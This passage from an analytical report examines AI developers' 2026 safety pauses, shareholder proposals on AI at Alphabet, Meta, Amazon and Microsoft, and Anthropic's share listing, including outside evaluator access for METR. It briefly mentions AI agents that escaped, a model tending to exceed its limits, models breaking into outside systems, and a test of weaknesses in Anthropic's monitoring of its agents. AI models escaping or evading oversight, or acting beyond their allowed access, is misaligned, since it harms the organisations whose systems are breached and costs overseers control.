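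This is the strongest case of restraint before harm among OpenAI's decisions in 2026. The company had a finished or nearly finished product, its staff found a fault, and it gave up the sales before any customer had used the model. Two things weaken the case. OpenAI might have missed an October release anyway, because evaluation of its most capable models was on hold. The US government had also ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. A developer that released a model with a known tendency to exceed its limits would have risked the same treatment.

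### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", and that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as people intend (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

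Anthropic gave more detail about this delay than OpenAI gave about its own pauses. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei called the resulting delays costly.

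If this account is accurate, Anthropic's delay is the best example of anticipatory costly restraint in 2026. The company had a choice, gave up time it considers valuable, and reported no loss that prompted the delay. But Amodei is the source for almost all of this, including the claim about incidents. Anthropic's July breaches could have led to the higher standard even if nothing new went wrong in the autumn. Some of the delay may also have been the ordinary engineering time needed to build secure clusters. The risk of falling behind was smaller than usual, because Anthropic's closest competitor had stopped training its most capable models in September. Under its policy, Anthropic would be willing to wait in a similar situation, though the policy did not require this delay.

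Raters get little credit for the delay. In July the Future of Life Institute had asked Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing and "restore credibility of commitments", so the delay at least relates to the institute's criticism. But Anthropic made a one-time decision and did not change its written policy.

In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law that would block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The proposed law is close to the rule that Anthropic dropped in February but would also bind competitors, which fits the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the rule. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, though he wrote that the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Thezvi doubts this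 promise because Amodei does not explain how he would reach that conclusion or why he would then stop.

Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they cited the September pause as a decision OpenAI made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. They did not settle how to enforce the limits.

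### Caution or positioning

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press article from late September, reports skeptical views of the companies' calls for caution. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said the calls seemed meant to win over investors before the companies' share sales and the midterm elections. He thinks large developers can keep smaller competitors out by presenting themselves as the safest bet. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, said the companies were choosing their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its training pause.

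Rolfes was explaining what the companies said, and his argument is stronger for the essays than for the pauses. A company can look responsible by publishing an essay about danger while giving up almost nothing, but it does give something up when it moves 150 engineers away from products or drops a release. OpenAI also postponed the share sale that its caution was supposed to help. Anthropic announced its longest delay on 30 November, eleven days after it had listed its shares and raised $81 billion, so it had no sale left to prepare for. It still had a share price to protect, but announcing that its next product will be late is an unlikely way to do that.

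The explanation that the pauses were damage control is harder to dismiss. Each pause up to the end of September followed a security incident or a discovery about a model's behavior, usually within weeks, and several came while the press was covering the problem. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's silence about the agents that escaped in May suggests that publicity mattered as well as danger. A comparison with Google weakly supports the same explanation. Google had a similar incident but announced no halt, and it had no upcoming share sale because its parent company has long been publicly traded. But Google's incident was smaller than OpenAI's, and no resignation at Google drew attention like Coxon's.

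Each reading fits some of the pauses. OpenAI's August and September halts were mainly reactions to accidents, even though they came before any reported financial loss. The shelved release and Anthropic's November delay look more like decisions to act early, and staff seem to have influenced the first. There is no record of a customer or investor asking for any of the pauses in advance.

Internal records showing when decisions were made would be the best evidence for choosing between the two readings. If OpenAI's managers had decided to slow down before journalists learned of an incident, concern about the danger would be the better explanation. The state investigators may be able to obtain such records, and outside evaluators with real access could check them. It would also help to know how much computing power each company had set aside for the training it paused, and what it used that power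 for instead.

Outsiders will be able to judge Anthropic's pause by how it handles the restart scheduled for January. Amodei said the pause would last at least six weeks, for reasons unrelated to the calendar. If Anthropic restarts on schedule without meeting its own security and alignment goals, those goals were not what delayed training. It could also extend the delay while OpenAI is training again, which it said in February it could not promise to do.

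## Shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

No investor is on record as having asked for the 2026 pauses, but shareholders have submitted many other proposals to publicly traded developers. Most of the AI proposals that have gone to a vote were at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta, and Microsoft has faced several. Nearly all of them lost, but they may still have had an effect, because a large minority vote can worry a board.

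### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Under federal Rule 14a-8, an eligible shareholder can require a company to print a proposal in its proxy statement, the document sent to all shareholders before the meeting. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that this matters to small investors because the company distributes the proposal with its own materials. A church pension plan can therefore put a proposal to every Alphabet shareholder without paying to reach them.

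Fund managers vote at many meetings each spring, and a lot of them buy recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that analyze the ballots. Glass Lewis, one of the largest, also provides the best figures on AI proposals, but its advice may have influenced the results it explains. Some large investors decide for themselves how to vote and announce their votes beforehand.

Companies can exclude shareholder proposals on certain grounds, for example that they concern ordinary business. Until late 2025, a company seeking to exclude a proposal normally asked the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement action, as Morgan Lewis' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8* (2025) describes. The staff sometimes refused. In January 2024 they told Apple and Disney to hold votes on AI proposals from the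 AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, because the requests went beyond ordinary business, according to CIO Dive.

On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop reviewing nearly all requests from companies to exclude shareholder proposals for the season ending 30 September 2026. They cited a shortage of time and resources after a long government shutdown, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025). A company still had to give 80 days' notice of an exclusion. But if it declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis, the SEC would reply that it had no objection, without assessing the company's reasoning, according to Baker Botts' *SEC To Defer To Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals* (2025). Baker Botts expected companies that excluded proposals this way to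 risk lawsuits and a bad reception from proxy advisers.

The change had its clearest effect on Amazon's ballot. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, the sponsors withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The change mattered much less at Alphabet, which filed one exclusion notice in each year, and at Meta, which filed two in 2025 and none in 2026.

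In August 2026 SEC staff stopped responding to exclusion requests altogether, and on 16 September the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that it had never had the authority to make the rule. Without the rule, state law and each company's bylaws would decide which proposals a company must print. In late November, A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) predicted a court challenge if the SEC goes ahead.

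### Why average support fell

AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The number of proposals rose over the same period and reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

*Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) attributes the declining support for climate initiatives at these companies to disappointing results and a political backlash. Glass Lewis points to the proposals themselves. In its view, investors won't override a board unless a sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and some of the newer requests told boards how to organize themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but average support can also fall because weaker proposals have been added. Comparing votes on similar requests over time helps separate that effect from a change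 in investors' views.

| Request | Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks of AI misinformation | Alphabet | 17.6% | – | 9.3% |
| Board oversight of AI | Alphabet | 7.4% | – | 3.7% |
| Use of outside data to train AI | Alphabet | – | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Use of outside data to train AI | Meta | – | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Effect of data centers on climate goals | Amazon | – | 20.1% | 18.4% |

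The 2024 percentages come from the vote counts in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the SEC. The two Alphabet requests in the top rows were worded differently in 2024 and 2026, so those comparisons are inexact. Still, support for both roughly halved, which suggests that investors became less willing to back AI proposals after 2024.

The further drop in average support in 2026 looks more like a change in the mix of proposals. Support for the three repeated requests barely changed. The new proposals included one on water use at Alphabet, which got 1.5% of the vote, and one for a worker-oriented AI council at Amazon, which got 0.001%. In an average of about ten proposals, one with almost no votes lowers the result by nearly a percentage point.

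Support fell mainly for social and environmental proposals, while support for giving every Alphabet share one vote stayed at about 31% in 2024, 2025 and 2026, even though the board opposed it each time. This pattern fits the political backlash better than a general trust in boards. Companies may also have begun to publish more about AI, so that another report seemed less necessary. The boards argued this, but none of the sources tests it.

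### What the founders' votes conceal

The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares that carry ten votes each, an arrangement known as dual-class shares. This gave them 60.8% of the votes at Meta's 2026 meeting and 52.9% at Alphabet's, although they own less than 20% of either company's economic value. No proposal can pass at either company unless a founder supports it.

Dividing a proposal's support by the share of votes that the founders do not hold gives an estimate of its support among other shareholders. The proposal on training data got 10.2% at Meta, where other shareholders hold 39.2% of the votes, and 12.3% at Alphabet, where they hold 47.1%. The estimate is 26% at both companies.

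This calculation assumes that the founders voted all their shares against the proposal and that all other shareholders voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, gives the certified counts needed to check both assumptions.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, must both have voted against the training-data proposal. It received 1.51 billion votes in favor, while Page controls about 3.9 billion votes and Brin about 3.6 billion, so neither can have voted his whole stake for it. Neither can have abstained or stayed away, because abstentions came to only about 50 million votes and only 1.2 billion votes were missing from the meeting.

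The second assumption is wrong because only 87% of Alphabet's possible votes were cast on the proposal, and the uncast votes belonged to other shareholders. Dividing by only the votes those shareholders cast raises the estimate from 26% to 31%.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* goes further and assumes that all holders of ten-vote shares, including the few who are not founders, sided with the board. This puts support among ordinary shareholders at 38%. The paper calls the method conservative, but it produces the highest possible estimate. The true figure would be lower if any of the non-founders with ten-vote shares backed a proposal or didn't vote.

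| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | Official result | Founders opposed, everyone voted | Founders opposed, actual turnout | All ten-vote shares opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 66% | 79% | 96% |
| Use of outside data to train AI | 12.2% | 26% | 31% | 38% |
| Risks of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 8% | 9% | 11% |

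The official results here count abstentions, which is why the training-data figure is 12.2% and not 12.3%.

The founders' shares made support for the AI proposals in the table look lower than it was, but none of them would have passed under any of these assumptions, even with equal voting. By contrast, a clear majority of outside shareholders supported the proposal for one vote per share under every assumption.

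Adjusting for the founders' votes also makes support at the three companies look more similar. The request for a report on data centers and climate goals got 18.4% at Amazon, where no founder has such control, compared with 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. The simplest adjustment raises Alphabet's figure to 16% and Meta's to 18%.

Meta could remove the need for estimates by publishing its voting results separately for each class of shares. Shareholders asked it to do so from 2027 in a proposal listed as *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* in the database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). The proposal failed, though nearly half of the outside shareholders appear to have supported it.

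### Misinformation reports at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet

Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, and the nonprofit Open MIC ran the first large campaign on generative AI. They asked each company for an annual report on the risks that AI-generated misinformation posed to its business and to the public, what it was doing about them, and how well those efforts worked.

The first of these proposals was presented at Microsoft in December 2023 by Krist Novoselic, a shareholder and former Nirvana bassist. He accused the company of releasing its AI-powered Bing "without the appropriate guardrails". In a reply reprinted in GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety*, the board called the requested report unnecessary. In July 2023 Microsoft had promised the US government an annual report on how it governs AI, the first due before June 2024.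 The proposal received 21.16% of the vote, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2023).

Microsoft had already promised something close to what the shareholders were asking for, so the vote can't have caused the promise. The government is a better explanation for it, since seven technology companies made commitments to the White House that month. Arjuna evidently did not consider the matter settled and filed another misinformation proposal in 2024. Shareholders rejected that one too, along with two others about AI, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*.

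Shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on the proposal in mid-2024. Meta's board pointed to its "five pillars of Responsible AI", and Alphabet's pointed to its risk frameworks and pre-launch testing, according to *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024). The proposal won about 17% of the vote at each company. Its sponsors calculated that it won 56.3% of independent shareholders' votes at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet (Open MIC, *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet*, 2024).

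The Meta result is another check on the arithmetic. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes, so 17% support overall would mean 44% of other shareholders' votes if everyone had voted. The sponsors' figure of 56.3% fits if about 13% of the votes went uncast, similar to Alphabet's 2026 meeting. At that turnout, the 2026 training-data proposal at Meta would have won about a third of the votes cast by outside shareholders, not 26%.

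Most of Meta's independent shareholders therefore probably supported the request. Neither Meta nor Alphabet appears to have published the requested report in the following year. In 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on misinformation again, this time on Vancity Investment Management's request for an outside assessment. By roughly the counting method the sponsors used in 2024, independent support had fallen from 46% to about 25%.

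In 2021, Microsoft shareholders approved a proposal from Arjuna on sexual harassment, and the company commissioned and released a report. Arjuna's later proposals made the same kind of request, but the 2021 one won a majority, which founders can't block at Microsoft. This suggests that the later proposals would have worked with majority support.

### Apple's 2024 vote on AI transparency

The AFL-CIO's investment funds asked Apple for a report on how it used AI in its business and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Their concerns included bias in hiring. Apple tried to exclude the proposal, but the SEC's staff did not allow it to. Apple then recommended that shareholders vote against the proposal.

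The proposal lost on 28 February 2024 with 37.5% of the vote, the highest support for any AI proposal discussed here. Two of Apple's ten largest shareholders, Norges Bank Investment Management and Legal & General Investment Management, had announced they would vote for it. Vanguard, BlackRock and Berkshire Hathaway, which together held about a fifth of the shares, probably did not support it, according to a Morningstar analyst quoted in ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*. If all three opposed it, about 47% of the remaining shares supported it.

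At the same meeting, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company would disclose more about its generative AI plans later in the year. The Canadian investor group Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE) credits the vote for this announcement. Rathbones, an investment manager that voted for the proposal, more cautiously calls the promise "one good sign" in *Apple*.

The timing is compatible with influence, because Apple must have known before the meeting that a large minority would vote for the proposal. But the unions had asked about ethics and the use of AI inside the company, while Cook talked about what Apple planned to do with the technology. Apple presented its generative AI features that June, which it would have done anyway to sell them. At best, this was a small disclosure in response to the proposal.

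### Reports on the data used to train AI

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative advocacy group, has submitted the same proposal to Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Alphabet. It asks each company to report on the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing AI, and on how it reduces them. The group cites copyright lawsuits, new regulation and the companies' privacy records. At Alphabet's 2025 meeting, it also argued that Google could use privacy to distinguish itself commercially from Microsoft and Meta (NLPC, 2025).

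Alphabet's board replied that its existing rules for AI and data provide comprehensive oversight. In 2025 the proposal received 11.57% of the vote at Apple, 9.93% at Meta and 12.37% at Alphabet, according to PRI. The 2026 results at Meta and Alphabet were almost identical.

Outside shareholders supported this proposal more than any other AI proposal at Alphabet and Meta in 2026. Sympathy for the sponsor's politics probably doesn't explain their support, because two proposals from other conservative groups at the same Alphabet meeting each got about 0.2%. Investors may see a financial risk here that they don't see elsewhere, given the copyright suits and Anthropic's agreement to settle one for $1.5 billion.

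Nothing suggests that the votes changed what either company discloses about its training data. Stanford's scores also had little effect on those disclosures. Because of the EU's disclosure rules, it will be hard to tell whether shareholders caused any later improvement.

### AI and Alphabet's audit committee

For Alphabet's 2026 meeting, SHARE, Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension fund PFA filed a proposal to give the board's audit committee formal responsibility for overseeing AI, including its effects on human rights. They objected that in October 2025 the board had removed civil and human rights from the committee's written duties, where they had been since 2020. They also named Microsoft and Meta among the companies that had already assigned AI to a board committee (SHARE press release, 2026).

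The board answered that its members had enough technical knowledge and that it had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The proposal got 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis suggested that investors may have feared overloading audit committees, which have been taking on more and more kinds of risk. If so, some may have voted no despite sharing the sponsors' concern.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* describes the AI oversight proposal as the only one that moved the company, because the new committee appeared before the vote. But the committee also predates the proposal's supporting statement, reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, which complains about the October 2025 changes. A likelier cause is a recent settlement between Alphabet and shareholders who had sued it, which the statement also mentions. In 2025 Alphabet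 settled a suit over its compliance with antitrust law, and press reports at the time said the terms included a separate board committee for risk and compliance. If the new committee came from that settlement, shareholders did change Alphabet's governance, but through a lawsuit over antitrust compliance rather than a proposal on AI.

Alphabet could still change the committee's duties before the next annual meeting, which is months away. Under the current rule, a company can refuse to include a proposal again if it got less than 5% at its first vote. This proposal would have cleared that threshold if the founders' votes were excluded, but they count, so Alphabet may be able to keep it off the 2027 ballot.

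### Proposals that never came to a vote

The averages leave out proposals that sponsors withdraw, including those withdrawn because a company agreed to act. They could therefore miss some successes, so withdrawn proposals matter as much as defeated ones.

Around the time of Apple's vote, SHARE withdrew a proposal at UnitedHealth Group after the health insurer agreed to publish a report on its use of AI, covering ethical guidelines, limits, oversight and how people can complain. The AFL-CIO withdrew proposals at Disney and Comcast in the same period. SHARE calls both withdrawals successful and expected disclosures from both companies, but it doesn't give the terms. The text of the Comcast proposal, in PRI's *AI Transparency Report at Comcast Corp*, is very similar to the one Apple's shareholders rejected.

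Disney had tried and failed to exclude its proposal. When a similar request received 37.5% of the votes at Apple, Disney's shareholders were still due to vote on 3 April 2024, and the possibility of a comparable result probably made Disney more willing to talk. This is good evidence that a proposal can have an effect without passing, and that a strong vote at one company may help sponsors at another.

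However, UnitedHealth, Disney and Comcast use AI but do not develop the most advanced models. They could easily describe their guidelines, and disclosure is the only known result. No similar agreement about AI is on public record at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. The closest candidates are three proposals that sponsors withdrew at Amazon in 2025 after the company tried to exclude them, but Glass Lewis does not report their subjects or whether Amazon offered anything. Companies and sponsors can also agree privately, so some concessions may have gone unannounced.

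Founders who hold a majority of the votes have less reason to bargain with the sponsors of shareholder proposals, since they know they will win the vote. Other companies will also have less reason to bargain if the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to print qualifying proposals in their proxy materials. According to Mondaq, the Commission argues that this requirement strengthens sponsors in negotiations. Without it, sponsors would have to pay to reach every shareholder, so their threat to force a vote would be much weaker.

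### How many proposals concerned catastrophic risk

Filings, press reports and PRI's database describe more than 20 AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft since 2023. The proposals covered misinformation, training data, targeted advertising, privacy, workers, censorship, oil and gas, water and the climate. None addressed catastrophic risk. No sponsor asked for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, for a plan to keep control of highly capable systems, or for a pledge to pause.

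The 2026 misinformation proposal at Alphabet, whose text is in PRI, uses the words "catastrophic" and "existential", but they refer to false information and to the future of generative AI as a product. The audit-committee proposal comes closest to addressing dangerous capabilities, because a committee responsible for AI risks could have examined them. But its sponsors presented it as a matter of human rights, lawsuits and regulation.

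The subjects of these proposals probably reflect who files them. At Alphabet in 2026, the sponsors were mainly religious, labor-linked and values-based funds and conservative advocacy groups, which applied their existing concerns to AI. Sponsors also need the votes of ordinary fund managers, who can recognize the cost of a copyright suit more easily than that of a danger that hasn't yet caused a loss. No shareholder vote had called for the changes that Google DeepMind or Meta made to its safety framework.

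## The request that Anthropic postpone its share sale

In October 2026, as Anthropic prepared for the largest share sale in history, a public pension official tried to use investors' leverage to slow the company down. Investors have more leverage before a share sale than the shareholders who filed proposals at Alphabet and Meta had, because those companies already had their money.

### Levine's letter

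Mark Levine, the elected comptroller who oversees New York City's finances and pension funds, wrote to Dario Amodei urging him to pause Anthropic's listing. The letter became public on 15 October, although Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* dates it to the day before. The pension funds provide for the retirement of more than 750,000 people, including teachers, police officers and firefighters, and held $330 billion at the end of August, according to Daily Sabah.

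Levine built his argument on Anthropic's own statements. In September Amodei had called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Journalists had reported that Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a share offer to buyers, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Levine reasoned that a company this worried about its technology should be as careful about the timing of its share sale as about the pace of its research. Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* reports that he asked Anthropic to wait until it had dealt with the problems of safety, governance and pace that it had raised. He added that investors would have to assess the same problems.

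The request had a precedent, since OpenAI had postponed its own listing a month earlier and cited safety. But the passages that the press quoted included no test for when Anthropic would have done enough.

In May, Levine had written a similar letter to SpaceX with New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund. They objected to reports that SpaceX would give its management unusual power over shareholders. SpaceX listed in June anyway. New York City Comptroller's *Raise Alarm on Reports of Proposed SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) puts the three investors' combined assets at more than $1 trillion. Levine seems to have written to Anthropic alone, representing about a third of that amount.

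### Why the city would own the shares anyway

When Levine wrote, the city's funds had about $7 million in Anthropic, or one dollar in every 47,000. They held it through private equity funds, according to CNA, and an outside manager normally decides what such funds buy and sell. Withdrawing that money would have made no difference to a company trying to raise tens of billions.

A listing would increase the city's stake whether or not Levine approved. Pension funds invest much of their money in index funds, which hold shares in every company on a published list in proportion to its market value. New York's funds track the Russell 3000, which covers nearly the whole US stock market. When a large company joins the index, fund managers have to buy its shares to match the index's return. The comptroller's office told reporters that the city would "automatically" become a long-term investor in Anthropic.

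If $100 billion of the city's money tracked the index and Anthropic made up 0.1% of it (both figures are hypothetical), the city would hold $100 million of Anthropic stock, about 14 times what it held in October. The stake would probably grow as early investors and employees sold their shares, because index providers usually count only the shares that the public can trade.

Forced buying by index funds gives a pension official a good reason to speak up before a listing, but it also weakens any threat not to invest. Levine could hardly warn Anthropic that the city would stay out when its own index funds were going to buy. The funds' trustees could formally decide to exclude the company, but Levine does not appear to have threatened that. Index funds also help the share sale itself, even though they buy from other investors after the listing and their money doesn't go to the company. Buyers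 in the sale know that these funds will soon need shares, so they can pay a little more.

### Whether the letter brought in outside evaluators

Anthropic did not immediately answer reporters' questions about the letter. The next morning, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) cited a post on X reporting that the company had contacted Levine. Neither side seems to have published what they discussed.

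On the day the letter became public, Anthropic also announced that it had begun giving staff-level access to METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The announcement could easily look like a concession to Levine.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March to May | METR publishes two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a test of its internal monitoring |
| 12 September | Amodei commits Anthropic to "employee-like access" for evaluators such as METR |
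| Late September | Anthropic signs the White House accord, which includes outside auditors or evaluators |
| 14 October | METR publishes the terms it wants from developers; Levine's letter carries this date |
| 15 October, morning in New York | First press reports of Levine's letter |
| 15 October, 1:20 p.m. in New York | Anthropic announces that METR's access has started |

The promise came 32 days before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic traced the arrangement to the commitment it had made "last month" and to the accord. Anthropic and METR also knew each other well. METR lists a project from March in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

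It is less clear when the two sides settled the terms, so the letter could still have had a smaller effect. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO* reported the letter at 19:48, presumably Beijing time, about five and a half hours before Anthropic's post. Anthropic may have received the letter a day earlier. In that time a company could bring forward an announcement, but could hardly find offices and computers for six outsiders and negotiate what they may publish.

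Anthropic does seem to have made concessions shortly before the announcement. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that a person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Bad press and METR's bargaining explain that change better than Levine's letter does, since nothing in the reported parts of the letter concerned evaluators.

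The coming sale may still have helped bring in METR. Anthropic was meeting prospective investors that same week, and an outside evaluator already at work would have reassured them. If so, the credit belongs to the listing itself, which Levine wanted to stop. No one involved has said that investors asked for METR.

### What METR's team may see and publish

Whatever prompted it, letting outsiders in is one of the more substantial practice responses any developer has made. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to these as long as it doesn't reveal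 the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Who is in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Enough for narrow investigations | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge | No evaluator named |
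| Third | Employee-like access | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Four days later, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He argued that METR has too few people, that its staff are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. He quoted METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. He wrote that an accountant with such ties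 would probably have to decline the audit.

The October terms answer part of this. An evaluator that can publish without approval can embarrass a company, and METR's report of vulnerabilities in March suggests it is willing to deliver bad news. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, though that rule doesn't cover friendships. The terms don't answer SE Gyges's last objection. Anthropic chose METR and appears free to end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Ending it would be embarrassing, particularly now that investors know about it, but that is a weaker safeguard than a law.

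### What the warnings in the S-1 do

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must submit to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It contained 93 pages of risk factors, including a warning that advanced AI models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Levine had cited press reports of this warning in his letter twelve days earlier, so the letter did not prompt it.

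A risk factor describes something that could make the investment lose value. US securities rules require a company to disclose the important ones. If the S-1 contains a significant false statement, or omits a significant fact that it should have included, people who bought the shares can sue to recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company can defend itself by showing that a buyer already knew about the problem, or that something else caused the loss. It therefore has a strong incentive to list anything that might go wrong.

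Written warnings also help protect a company when its optimistic forecasts fail, because courts can dismiss a complaint about a forecast that came with specific warnings. This matters particularly in a first share sale, which a federal law that shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits doesn't cover. An investor who lost money after an accident with a Claude model would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger.

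The protection has limits, and a company can't safely describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that investors could pursue a case against Alphabet, which had left its risk warnings unchanged after finding a privacy flaw in its social network Google+. Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations' systems, so the company had a legal reason to be candid about such incidents.

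Disclosing risk factors also protects a company only against claims by its investors. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A signed statement that the models might be catastrophic could help those groups show what the company knew.

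None of these rules requires a company to reduce the risks it describes. Anthropic could have published the same 93 pages without changing anything in its laboratories. The S-1 therefore counts as disclosure, which Anthropic made because of the law rather than because of outside critics.

Anthropic's warning to investors may matter more in practice. According to Al Bayan, the company said it might slow or stop developing its technology if it concluded that the risks of continuing exceeded the available safeguards. This is weaker than a commitment to pause because it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do so. But it tells buyers that the company may give up profit for safety, so a shareholder who later objects to a delay will find it harder to claim to have been misled. On 30 November, when Anthropic postponed training its next model, its shareholders had already had the warning for five weeks, which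 probably made the delay legally safer, though it did not cause it.

### Warren's letter and Levine's second warning

On 27 October Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei with a similar complaint. Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* quotes her objection that people with retirement savings in index funds would "quickly become Anthropic shareholders". She also wrote that public pensions were already heavily exposed to Anthropic, which may be true of some but was not true of New York City's.

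Warren also expected the influx of public capital to "catapult" the development of Anthropic's technology while the public was still debating its risks. This is the best reason to think that postponing the sale would have made a difference to safety. But Anthropic could have kept training models with money from private investors, and as a private company it would not have had to publish a long account of its risks and finances. Amodei argued the opposite of Warren on the day of the listing, saying that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Both views are plausible, since a company with ample cash can afford to wait but can also buy more computers.

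By early November Levine had repeated his warning and extended it to the weakening of shareholders' rights, the subject of his SpaceX letter. The two concerns partly conflict. With more power, Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could press for more caution, but they could also resist the next costly delay. The subjects of past shareholder proposals at other developers give little reason to expect them to press for caution. Because a trust helps to choose Anthropic's board, more of the decision about whether to delay rests with people who do not answer to the market.

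### The sale

The listing went ahead on 19 November, five weeks after Levine's letter and in the month Anthropic had planned.

| Stage | Price per share |
| --- | --- |
| Range in the updated S-1, early November | $70 to $78 |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 |
| Close on the first day | Just over $97 |

Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The sale broke the record SpaceX set in June, when it raised $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The offer price valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. The shares rose on a day when US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above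 IPO price*).

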